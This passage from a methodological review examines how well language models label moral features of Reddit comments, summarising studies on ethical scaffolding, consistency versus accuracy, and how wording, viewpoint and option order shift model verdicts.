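|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.38 | 4.08 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.36 | 5.61 | 4.79 | 2.16 | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o | 4.51 | 5.78 | 4.79 | 2.12 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.71 | 5.90 | 5.12 | 2.28 | 2.18 |
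| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.08 | 4.89 | 3.04 | 2.32 | 2.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.55 | 5.51 | 5.16 | 1.70 | 1.67 |

Gemini came closest to people on character, rating it only a third of a point higher, but it rated the wish to help 2.3 points higher and hostility 1.5 points lower. People apparently suspected that a doctor who went straight to the press wanted to hurt someone or gain something. Gemini rated the doctor as almost selfless, but as having only slightly above-average character. Llama came closest to people on the wish to help, even though its ratings didn't distinguish the character of the silent doctor from that of the doctor who went to the press.

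The models' ratings of motive and character were also less closely linked than people's. People tended to rate Dr Bauer's character about 0.14 points lower for each extra point of hostility they saw, after accounting for the other motives. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This is weaker evidence than the averages, because the models' ratings often bunched at the ends of the scale, which can hide a relationship. For example, Gemini gave the maximum rating for duty every time Dr Bauer told the hospital or the authorities.

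The story gives no motive, so nobody can say whose account of Dr Bauer is correct. The models' answers may just be more charitable than people's, and perhaps fairer. The finding also comes from only one story, and Wu and Dreher didn't register their analysis plan in advance. But the models were told to answer as an ordinary person would, and by that standard they got the motives wrong.

A correct blame label doesn't guarantee that the intent or motive label is also correct. Suppose a forum user reports a colleague to their boss, and a model correctly records that a commenter doesn't blame the user. If the model must also record a motive, it might enter "wanted to help others" when the commenter thinks the user acted out of spite but was within their rights. A researcher who checked only the blame labels would miss this error.

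This risk is an inference, because both experiments tested models' own judgments, not how they label comments. A model may well recognise an open accusation such as "you only did it to humiliate her". The risk is greatest when the comment doesn't mention a motive, because the model must rely on its own assumptions. The form should therefore allow "not stated", and people should check the motive field separately, including on comments where the model labelled the blame correctly.

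## Ethical principles in the prompt and their effect on coherence

When a comment leaves something unsaid, a model has to rely on its own assumptions unless the prompt tells it what to do. Researchers have therefore tried adding moral principles, ethical theories or ordered reasoning steps to prompts, a practice called ethical scaffolding. These three prompts ask for the same two labels:

| Version | Prompt |
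|---|---|
| Plain | Does this comment mention harm? Does it mention fairness? Answer yes or no to each. |
| With definitions | Harm: the commenter says or implies that someone suffered in body, feelings or money. Fairness: the commenter appeals to equal treatment, fair shares or what someone deserves. Label the commenter's concerns, not your own. Does this comment mention harm? Does it mention fairness? Answer yes or no to each. |
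| With ordered steps | (The same definitions, then:) 1. List everyone the comment mentions. 2. Copy out any words about what happened to them or what they are owed. 3. Compare those words with each definition. 4. Answer yes or no to each question. |

The comment about the guitar contains the phrase "half of it was his anyway" but not the word "fair", so a model given the plain prompt could reasonably answer "no" on fairness. The definitions mention fair shares, which makes it clear that the phrase counts as fairness, and the steps make the phrase harder to overlook.

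None of these prompts calls for the model's own view of what is right. In most research on scaffolding, researchers do ask for that view, after giving the model an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, in which the morality of an act depends on its effect on everyone's well-being. Of the five main studies of scaffolding and coherence discussed here, only the one on German texts tests how well models label what other people wrote.

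### Coherent answers that are wrong

Researchers often say that scaffolding makes a model more coherent, which can mean several things:

- repeatability: the model gives the same answer when it receives the same prompt again
- stability under rewording: the answer stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't
- fit between reason and verdict: the model's explanation supports its answer

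Accuracy differs from all of these because it depends on the reference label. Suppose a model labels every comment as not mentioning fairness, and always gives the reason that the commenter doesn't appeal to it. The model is repeatable and stable, and its reasons fit its answers, but it misses every comment about fairness.

Incoherence proves that a model makes mistakes. If a model labels the same comments twice and gives different yes-or-no answers for 20% of them, one of the two answers for each of those comments must be wrong, so its average accuracy over the two runs is at most 90%. If the two runs agree completely, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

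A model's labels can be consistent but misleading if the prompt defines a category wrongly. In an experiment reported in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), GPT-4o mini read 1,799 explanations, written by itself and five other OpenAI models, and named the ethical theory behind each one. It labelled each explanation three times, and all three labels agreed in 95% to 97% of cases. Contractualism asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, but the prompt described it as concern for relationships, empathy and vulnerable people, which is closer to a different theory, care ethics. GPT-4o mini chose contractualism for 35.5% of the explanations, more than any other theory, and repeating the labelling would not have exposed the faulty definition. The researchers acknowledge the problem and used better definitions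 in their main analysis.

A model's verdict can also contradict its reasoning. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) includes an example from the small model Llama 3.2 3B, which had to decide whether the value of well-being supports or opposes removing a tumour. The model wrote that removal "can be considered a positive action" but then answered "oppose".

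Good reasoning doesn't guarantee an answer that people would accept. In a pilot study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave the reasoning of six OpenAI models average scores above 80 out of 100 for ethical soundness. But on Social Chemistry 101, a set of everyday situations that people rated from very bad to very good, the same models chose the human rating only 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five ratings.

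### Which additions make verdicts more accurate

Chakraborty and colleagues tested scaffolding on 12 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 3 billion to 123 billion parameters. Some of their prompts combined a value system with an ethical theory. They used four value systems:

- moral foundations theory
- Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security and benevolence
- Hofstede's dimensions for comparing national cultures
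- Rokeach's list of 36 life goals and ways of behaving

The eight theories were deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism, virtue ethics (good character), care ethics (empathy and relationships), rights-based ethics, contractarianism (rules that people would agree to), ethical pluralism (a balance of several principles) and pragmatic ethics (practical solutions over fixed doctrines). The model first analysed a case using the value system and gave an answer. It then reconsidered the case using the theory and gave a final answer.

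Other prompts set out a four-step way of reasoning without naming a theory. The six strategies tested were a general step-by-step evaluation, weighing risks against benefits, taking the perspective of each person affected, imagining different versions of the case, tracing its consequences, and reasoning from first principles. In the first-principles version, the model breaks the case down into basic truths, works out how they bear on the value in question, draws a conclusion and summarises its reasoning.

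The researchers tested all 32 combinations of values and ethical theories, and all six strategies, on two of the models. Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy of the combinations, at 62.7%, but moral foundations theory with deontology reached 62.3%. That gap is far too small to show that one combination is better. First-principles reasoning performed best of the six strategies.

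All 12 models then answered questions from four datasets, using the two winning prompts and two simpler ones. Value Kaleidoscope asks whether a value such as autonomy supports or opposes an action. UniMoral contains dilemmas with two options. The deontology part of ETHICS, a widely used test of moral judgment, asks whether duties and excuses are reasonable. The researchers call the fourth dataset MoralCoT, but its 148 stories about queue-jumping and other rule-breaking appear to be the MoralExceptQA scenarios that Kwon and colleagues used. These are the average accuracies of the 12 models:

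| Dataset | Verdict only | Free reasoning, then verdict | Schwartz's values and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 68.5% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| UniMoral | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| MoralCoT | 58.3% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 67.2% |
| ETHICS (deontology) | 59.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 67.7% |

In the researchers' regression, which accounts for differences between models and datasets, the gain over a bare verdict was 3.6 points for free reasoning, 3.7 for Schwartz's values with care ethics, and 7.3 for first principles. Naming the values and theory therefore added almost nothing to the gain from free reasoning. On ETHICS, eight of the 12 models did worse with the named values and theory than with free reasoning.

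First-principles reasoning helped, but the size of the gain is less certain. The researchers chose this strategy because it did best on the same four datasets they used to measure the gain, so the reported figure is probably a little too high. The first-principles prompt in the paper's appendix also contains the correct answer, although the researchers say they supplied answers only when producing training material for a smaller model. Their account is probably right, because the models scored between 54% and 79% with first-principles prompting, and models given the answers should have scored much higher.

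The paper claims both that small models benefit most from scaffolding and that large models do, but the results show no clear pattern by model size. Averaged over the four datasets, first-principles reasoning raised accuracy by 5 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 11 points for Olmo 7B and 8 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper also claims that scaffolding improves coherence, but the researchers measured only accuracy and F1.

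Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, tested larger commercial models alongside an open one: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They compared ten prompting strategies:

| Strategy | What it adds to the question |
|---|---|
| Zero-Shot | nothing |
| Zero-Shot-CoT | a request to reason first (CoT stands for "chain of thought") |
| Few-Shot | five solved examples |
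| Few-Shot-CoT | five solved examples with brief reasoning |
| Role Prompting | a role for the model to play |
| Value-Grounded | values to consider |
| Plan-and-Solve | a short plan before the answer |
| First-Principles | reasoning from basic principles |
| Self-Correct | a review and revision of the model's own answer |
| Thought-Experiment | several stages of hypothetical reasoning |

On short everyday dilemmas from ETHICS, scaffolding made little difference for some models. Claude reached 94% and Gemini 93% without it, about the same as with their best strategies. GPT-4.1 did best with Plan-and-Solve, at 96%, and DeepSeek with Few-Shot-CoT, at 92%.

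Scruples was much harder for the models. It contains real posts from r/AmItheAsshole, and the model has to choose one of the forum's five verdicts. Few-Shot-CoT was the best strategy for Claude (66%) and Gemini (60%), and Gemini's next best strategy reached only 49%. Role Prompting was best for GPT-4.1 (60%). First-Principles was best for DeepSeek (59%), though Few-Shot did about as well.

Across the four models, Few-Shot-CoT and Plan-and-Solve beat Self-Correct and Thought-Experiment on every dataset of moral judgments. The last two strategies also used far more tokens (short pieces of text). On ETHICS, they often used more than 2,500 per question and sometimes about 13,000, while GPT-4.1 used 642 with Plan-and-Solve.

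Thomas and colleagues caution that they tested only one version of each strategy, so a better designed review stage might still help. Their scoring program also had to find the verdict in free text, which is harder in a long answer. The solved examples came from the same dataset as the questions, so the models may have learned how that dataset is labelled without getting better at moral judgment. Small classifiers similarly learned from labelled comments how often to expect a moral foundation.

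### Whether a model should stick to one theory

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether language models would judge better if they stuck to one ethical theory. When they asked three models to reason in four steps, the leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. A person who switches like this, arguing from duty in one sentence and from consequences in the next, can seem to be looking for any reason that suits them.

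Their experiment varied two things independently. Some prompts set out four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. Others let the model answer in its own way. Within each group, some prompts left the choice of theory open, while others required one of five: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism or contractarianism. Six OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) judged 100 scenarios under each condition, and these were their average accuracies:

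| | Free choice of theory | One required theory |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

The models followed the instruction. The required theory dominated in 96.2% of the responses with steps and 95.6% of those without. But accuracy didn't improve in free-form answers, and it was 7.4 points lower in answers with steps.

Huang and colleagues call their explanation "structured pluralism". They think the steps help by letting a model combine several theories in an organised way, so restricting it to one theory removes the benefit.

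If that were true, then among models that choose freely, answers that draw on several theories should be more accurate. In the researchers' larger test of GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on 1,200 scenarios, answers with the same leading theory throughout were right 63.8% of the time, and those that switched at every step were right 61.8%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of what structured pluralism would lead us to expect. The researchers suggest that easy cases lead to both consistent reasoning and correct answers, which could hide a benefit from mixing theories but isn't evidence that there is one.

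The switches between theories may also mean little. At each step, a model divided 100 points among the five theories to identify the leading one, which received only 36 points on average. A small shift in points could therefore count as a switch.

The lower accuracy may have a simpler explanation. The 53.4% is an average over five theories, some of which may have done much worse than others. For example, two theories scoring 61% and three scoring about 48% would give the same average, and the lesson would be to avoid those three.

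The models may also have lost points for following the ethical principles in the prompt. The reference labels reflect everyday morality, which doesn't follow any single theory. A strict Kantian, for example, would condemn a kind lie that most people would forgive, so a model that correctly applied Kantian principles would be marked wrong.

The instructions could also have conflicted. If the researchers kept the same four steps when they required one theory, they were telling the model to consider multiple perspectives and to use only one theory. The experiment suggests that imposing a theory can cancel the benefit of ordered steps, at least on these 100 scenarios, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from mixing theories.

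People don't seem to find explanations that mix ethical theories incoherent. Three annotators gave explanations an average coherence score of about 81 out of 100, whether or not the leading theory changed. A model gave higher scores to explanations with a single theory, but it was instructed to give those 80 to 100 points and to give explanations that switched theories 20 to 50. The annotators were asked only for one overall score, so they might have noticed the changes if asked about them directly.

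Sticking to one theory may have a different benefit, which is making a model's judgments harder to overturn. When Huang and colleagues tried to talk Llama and Qwen out of their judgments, the models changed or modified their position in 68% of attempts if their reasoning had kept to one theory and 88% if it had not. The test used only 40 pieces of reasoning, and most of the gap came from arguments about consequences. It also doesn't show whether the original judgments were right, and keeping a wrong judgment is not an improvement.

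### Small edits and opposite arguments

A good test of stability also includes edits that should change the answer. In ETHICS, for example, "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" is acceptable, but replacing "loved" with "hated" makes it unacceptable. Thomas and colleagues built 200 pairs, each with an original scenario and a slightly edited one. The edit changes the correct answer in half of the pairs, so a model that ignored the edits would do badly on those and well on the rest.

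The most stable strategy varied by model. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on the edited scenarios for GPT-4.1 with Role Prompting and Gemini with Value-Grounded, and by about 4 points for Claude with First-Principles and DeepSeek with Plan-and-Solve. Claude gained 9 points with Self-Correct, but only because its accuracy on the original scenarios was so low.

These figures compare overall accuracy, so they can hide changes that cancel out. If an edit causes ten new mistakes and corrects ten old ones, accuracy stays the same. The researchers also ran each prompt only once per question, so they didn't measure repeatability.

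*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports a much more alarming result, with contradiction rates of up to 78%. The researchers wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts based on deontology, three on utilitarianism and three on virtue ethics, without naming the theories. Three fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered all 36 prompts. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic with help from Google's Gemini, then checked for contradictions between each pair of the three answers a model gave for the same scenario and theory.

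The 78% figure comes from seven pairs out of nine, all from one scenario with deontological prompts. Across all scenarios, theories and models, the published results include 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or 18%. Llama accounts for ten of the 19.

In the scenario behind the 78%, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One prompt contains the argument that lying to her violates a universal duty, followed by the question "Is this morally correct?" Another contains the argument that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, followed by the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second. Because the prompts contain opposing arguments, they test whether a model's judgment stays the same despite a one-sided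 argument as well as a change of wording.

Even the contradictions are debatable. Llama wrote in one answer that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on the long-term consequences. The researchers counted the answers as inconsistent because the logical statements "do not completely align", but most readers would probably find them compatible.

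Sometimes the theory requires a change of answer. In one utilitarian prompt for a scenario about library funding, money for small rural branches would do more good than money for busy city ones. In another, an even split would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian could support the small branches in the first case and oppose the even split in the second, because the facts have changed.

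The 78% is the highest rate in a very small test, and it includes conflicts between stated reasons as well as between verdicts. It therefore doesn't mean that models reverse their moral verdicts 78% of the time when someone rephrases a question. Nokhiz and colleagues also didn't compare the answers with reference labels, so we can't tell from their results whether the more consistent models were more accurate.

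### What scaffolding does for labels

The best evidence about labelling comes from *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), which contains 11,503 short German passages from parliamentary debates, newspapers, books and Wikipedia discussion pages. The task was to find "moralizations", passages that use a moral value to support a demand, such as "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals". A neutral report about research on child poverty is not a moralization, even though it mentions a moral problem.

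Five models labelled 1,584 test passages using seven prompts each. The models were Llama 4 Scout, Cohere's Command A, Mistral Small 3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shortest prompt gave only minimal instructions. The others defined a moralization in detail and told the model to identify the values, demands and people involved before deciding. Some added ten examples, and some required the model to explain its reasoning. These are the average F1 scores of the five models, counting "yes" and "no" labels equally:

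| Prompt | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.53 | not tested |
| Detailed instructions with steps | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| The same, with ten examples | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Instructions based on the annotators' manual | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Detailed instructions raised the average score by 0.16 to 0.19. Explanations made almost no difference on average, but they raised some scores substantially and lowered others. With the detailed steps and no examples, requiring an explanation raised Llama's score from 0.69 to 0.75 but lowered Mistral's from 0.68 to 0.64. Skorski and Landowska also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made no noticeable difference when models labelled moral foundations.

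On a smaller set of 150 passages, the explanations made the models agree with one another more but didn't improve overall performance. A researcher who used agreement between models as a sign of quality would have overrated the prompts with explanations.

Some of that agreement may come from shared mistakes. Becker and colleagues found that models often flagged a passage just because it contained a word such as "duty" or "responsibility", even in a neutral description or a quotation.

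The two weakest models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small, were also the most consistent from one prompt to another. They mislabelled neutral passages more often than the stronger models did. This may explain their consistency, since a model that answers "yes" to almost everything will rarely change its answer when the prompt changes.

Five annotators labelled the 150 passages with the same detailed instructions as the models, and they didn't agree completely either. The two student assistants found moralizations in 23% to 24% of the passages, the three experts in 38% on average, and the models in 59%. The experts had worked on the project for more than a year, and the written definition evidently left out some of what they had learned.

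When labelling comments, a researcher should therefore start by defining each field in detail. Direct evidence supports this, although the prompts in the German study combined definitions with ordered steps, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Solved examples have less certain benefits. They helped some models judge forum posts but didn't consistently help models find moralizations.

Ethical theories are the least likely to carry over to labelling. A theory is a way to judge conduct, but a labeller has to report how someone else judged it. A model prompted to read the guitar comment as a utilitarian might weigh the overdue rent against the brother's grief and record that the sale was justified, even though the commenter never said so. No study here tested this directly, but prompting a model to do its own moral reasoning seems more likely to cause such mistakes than defining the fields.

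Asking the model to quote the words that support its labels should help people check them, but the model may quote the wrong words. When Becker and colleagues asked models to find the exact phrases that expressed moral values and name the foundation behind each, F1 was at most 0.22, even with partial credit for overlapping phrases. Some of the misses were only disagreements about where a phrase begins and ends.

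Researchers also have to decide whether to ask for the explanation before or after the label, since the order can affect the answer. They should choose the prompt before looking at their main results, because trying several and keeping the one with the most convenient results can produce a false finding.

Repeated runs and reworded prompts are still worth the small extra effort, because comments that receive different labels are good candidates for people to check. But people should also check some of the comments that receive the same label every time. On 12 of the 150 German passages, at least 80% of the model runs gave one answer and at least 80% of the people gave the other.

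## How wording, viewpoint and question format change the verdict

A model should give the same answer about a text however the text is presented or the question is asked. The largest test of this on r/AmItheAsshole, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, uses models' own verdicts. Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 11 edited versions of each, which they told it to do without changing the conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then gave 129,156 verdicts on the edited posts. A verdict counted as changed if it differed from the model's most common answer in three runs on the original post.

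### Eleven edits to the same posts

| Edit | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a sentence | The poster's height, age and weight disappear | 7.9% |
| Change a trivial detail | A conversation now takes place over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Add an irrelevant detail | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| First person, without Reddit terms | "AITA for saying…" becomes "Am I at fault for saying…" | 21.3% |
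| Third person | "I dated my ex" becomes "The main person dated their partner" | 27.3% |
| Add self-criticism | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Add blame from others | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| Admit a pattern | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| Add self-justification | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Add support from others | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
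| Give the other party a pattern | "This is just how she always acts" | 10.6% |

The averages are 7.5% for the three surface edits, 24.3% for the two viewpoint edits and 10.8% for the six persuasion edits.

Some verdicts would have changed even without edits, because models don't always give the same answer to the same post. On the original posts, the three runs did not all give the same verdict in 4% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 13% for DeepSeek, with the other two models in between. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat the effect of surface edits as mostly noise.

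That comparison slightly understates the effect of surface edits, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new verdict has to differ. If a model gives its less common verdict on a post one time in ten, three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a new verdict will differ from the most common of the three only 12% of the time. Surface edits changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although its three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts, so the edits probably do have a small effect. Some of them may not be trivial, since one removed the poster's weight from a post about body image.

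### What else changes with the viewpoint

Posts on the forum are already in the first person, so the first-person version hardly changes the viewpoint. It mainly removes the Reddit vocabulary and rewords the closing question, yet it changed 21.3% of verdicts, only 6 percentage points fewer than the third-person version.

The instructions also differed between the original and rewritten posts. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum and offered its five codes, such as YTA and NAH. For the rewritten posts, it referred to an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". Naming the forum may lead a model to answer as its commenters would. The researchers would need to test the original posts with the new instructions as well to separate the effect of the new text from that of the new question.

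Rewriting a post in the third person can also change what a reader can reasonably infer. In the published example, the poster's ex gave them an old gaming chair because they needed one, and told them after the breakup to keep it. In the rewritten excerpt, a partner gives the main person a chair and tells them to keep it, with no mention of the breakup. This omits the context that shows the ex was giving up a claim to the chair. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can alter how much agency and intent a story implies.

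Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. One reviewer reported smaller unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, but the published agreement rate implies that only one post was flagged by both. The 24.3% is therefore good evidence that rewriting a post and its question together changes verdicts, but weaker evidence that changing the viewpoint alone does.

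In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) kept the instructions the same. They took 550 sentences from ETHICS, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", changed who each was about, and had nine models label them fair or unfair. Compared with sentences about "I", Grok 4 Fast, the most accurate model, labelled sentences about "you" fair 7 percentage points less often and third-person sentences 5 points more often. All nine models labelled third-person sentences fair more often than second-person ones, Llama 3.2 3B by 36 points.

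This could matter on r/AmItheAsshole, where commenters usually address the poster as "you" and describe the other party in the third person. But the models were judging whether a claim was fair, not identifying whether a commenter had raised fairness.

The prompt can also give the model a viewpoint. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), telling models to imagine being the narrator of a dilemma raised the average moral score from 2.72 to 3.30 for GPT-4o and from 2.71 to 3.83 for Llama 4 Maverick. Higher scores appear to mean less blame for the narrator. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models on a task closer to labelling, judging whether a reply would change a poster's mind. When they answered as outside observers instead of as the poster, all eight missed more of the persuasive replies but wrongly flagged fewer of the others as persuasive.

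### Persuasion that backfires

Edits that made the poster look worse generally shifted verdicts towards blame. Saying that other people blamed the poster had the largest effect, raising the share of YTA verdicts by 4.3 percentage points. Edits meant to clear the poster were less successful. Of the verdicts that switched between blaming and clearing the poster, 938 switched to clearing and 1,404 to blaming. Self-justification raised the share of YTA verdicts by 1.9 points.

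In one post, the poster worries about a girlfriend whose caffeine habit causes severe anxiety. When she asks for Earl Grey, the poster asks if she is sure and tries to gently discourage her. Three of the four models blamed nobody. After Gemini replaced the post's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed the poster.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. A simpler explanation is that the edit removes signs of doubt or regret. Gemini was told to delete statements such as "I probably overreacted", and in another post it removed "I felt bad for blowing up". Many people would judge a poster who regrets an outburst less harshly than one who doesn't, so a changed verdict isn't clearly a mistake. Likewise, an admission that the poster has done this before is new evidence.

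These shifts don't count as bias amplification, because nobody asked people to judge the same edited posts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgments also change with order and wording, and that it is unsettled whether models' judgments change more.

### Verdict first, explanation first or free advice

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for a verdict. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation, and a second version reversed that order. A third put the instructions in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, and only the post in the user's message. In the fourth, the model received the post without instructions and replied with free-form advice, which GPT-4.1 mini then sorted into verdicts.

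The table shows the share of verdicts on 100 unedited posts that differed from those given under the standard prompt. The first column shows how often the three earlier runs on all the original posts disagreed.

| Model | Repeated runs disagree | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Free advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
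| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most repeatable verdicts but was by far the most sensitive to where the instructions were placed. A researcher who only repeated the same prompt would have thought its verdicts were very stable.

On the full set of 1,200 original and edited texts, any two of the three structured formats agreed on an average of 67.6% of verdicts (kappa 0.55), although the detailed results for each model average about 73%. The set was unusually difficult because the researchers chose equal numbers of texts that GPT-4.1 had labelled YTA, NTA, ESH and NAH. Agreement would probably be higher on a typical sample, because NTA verdicts were the most stable and made up 56% of verdicts on the original posts.

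The paper also reports that only 35.7% of cases matched across "all three protocols", a figure that appears to include free-form advice. The detailed results show complete agreement across the three structured formats on 59% to 68% of texts, depending on the model.

A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Models chose ESH or NAH 20.5% of the time when the explanation came first, compared with 15.2% when the verdict came first. Extended reasoning hardly made the verdicts more stable. It raised complete agreement across the structured formats from 67.8% to 69.2% for Claude, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for V3.

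Sorting errors could account for many of the changed verdicts in the free-advice results. Two people who sorted a sample of the replies into five categories agreed at a kappa of only 0.57, though they reached 0.76 on whether a reply blamed the poster at all. On the five categories, GPT-4.1 mini had a kappa of just 0.36 with one person and 0.47 with the other. It put 40% of the replies under "no verdict", while the people put 15% to 19% there.

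The models seem to blame posters less when giving free-form advice. In that format, 775 verdicts changed from blaming the poster to clearing them, and only 100 changed the other way. GPT-4.1 mini agreed well with people on the binary question of blame, with agreement of 0.79 to 0.90.

Free text can be much easier to sort if the prompt asks for a decision. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families respond to 20 dilemmas in free text, choosing between two actions in each. Two models from different families then sorted the answers and agreed on 99.3% of them. Huang also checked difficult cases by hand and found the direction of the decisions similarly stable.

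### The names and order of the options

Even the names of the options can change a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the names from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices and 53% of Llama 2 7B's. Some of this was ordinary randomness, since adding vertical bars between parts of the prompt changed 11% of the larger model's choices.

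The researchers also tested easy cases in which one option killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99.7% of the time with the original names and 97.7% with letters, so for this model the names mattered mostly when the choice was hard. Llama 2 7B fell from 91% to 53%, close to guessing.

A preference for one label can look like a moral preference if the options are unevenly split between the labels. In the experiment that Oh and Demberg re-examined, men appeared about three times as often under one label as under the other, so a model that always chose the same label would have appeared to have a gender preference.

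Newer models have similar problems. The wording, labelling or order of the answer options affected all 23 model configurations that Huang tested. The effects were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. On yes-or-no questions, the Gemini models favoured whichever option came first, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the last. Changing the labels could reverse the direction of the effect, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

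### Unrelated stories before the question

The unrelated stories that Shaw and colleagues put before forum posts also changed models' answers to shorter questions. The full set had 30 short stories and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a train station. In a neutral one, you brush out your hair after a party.

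On easy choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of choosing the moral action was 96% without a story, 76% after a neutral story and 67% after an unpleasant one. Most of the drop after unpleasant stories therefore came from adding any story at all. Qwen3 4B's average was 98% without a story, 99% after a neutral one and 86% after an unpleasant one, so for that model the unpleasantness itself mattered.

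GPT-4.1 stayed at about 99% or higher on these choices, but when it was asked whether everyday actions were wrong, its average probability of answering "It's wrong" rose from 29% to 35% after neutral stories. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce its effect, and increased the effect in two of the small models. Letting models reason first reduced the effect without removing it.

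### Designing a form for moral features

Most of these experiments tested models' own judgments. Labels extracted from comments may be more stable, especially when a comment says "YTA" outright, but fields such as intent require more inference, so how the question is asked could affect them more.

Researchers should use the same instructions, answer labels and order of fields for every comment. If they change any of these between comments from two different years, a difference between the years may come from that change. Keeping them the same prevents this false comparison, though it doesn't make the labels correct.

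It makes sense to ask for the supporting quotation before the label and to ask about blame last, so that a verdict can't influence the model's answers about harm or intent. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) offers some support, because adding a required field before the answer improved classification in every model that had room to improve. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), models did better on mathematical tasks when they reasoned freely before filling in a structured answer. But the sample form in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) puts the score before the reasoning. In the German study, asking for explanations changed moral labels little on average, so researchers should test the order on their own comments.

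In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts that varied when a model judged the same post again were also more likely to change after an edit, which is another reason to repeat runs. But GPT-4.1's results show that repeating runs isn't enough, so researchers should also label a sample with the fields and answer options in a different order.

That test should include the "not stated" option. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving the "unknown" option on a test of social bias made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions. The overall share of abstentions changed by less than 3 percentage points, so individual labels can change even when the totals barely do.

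Each comment should go to the model in its original wording and in a separate request. Rewriting comments in the third person to protect privacy could change the labels, and other people's comments in the same prompt might act as distractors.

If verdicts often switch between ESH and YTA when the form changes, researchers can report only whether the commenter blames the poster and keep the finer labels in the data. This broader category also needs testing, because 58% of the changed verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edited posts switched between blaming and not blaming the poster. If 40% of comments are labeled as blaming the poster under one version of the form and 48% under another, the researcher should report both figures and have people label a sample to find out which is more accurate.

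## Moral decisions in which models exaggerate human biases

Cheung and colleagues gave people and models the same dilemmas, which let them test whether models exaggerate a human bias. Models showed a stronger omission bias (here, a preference for inaction) than people did, and only models tended to answer "no".

### One dilemma asked four ways

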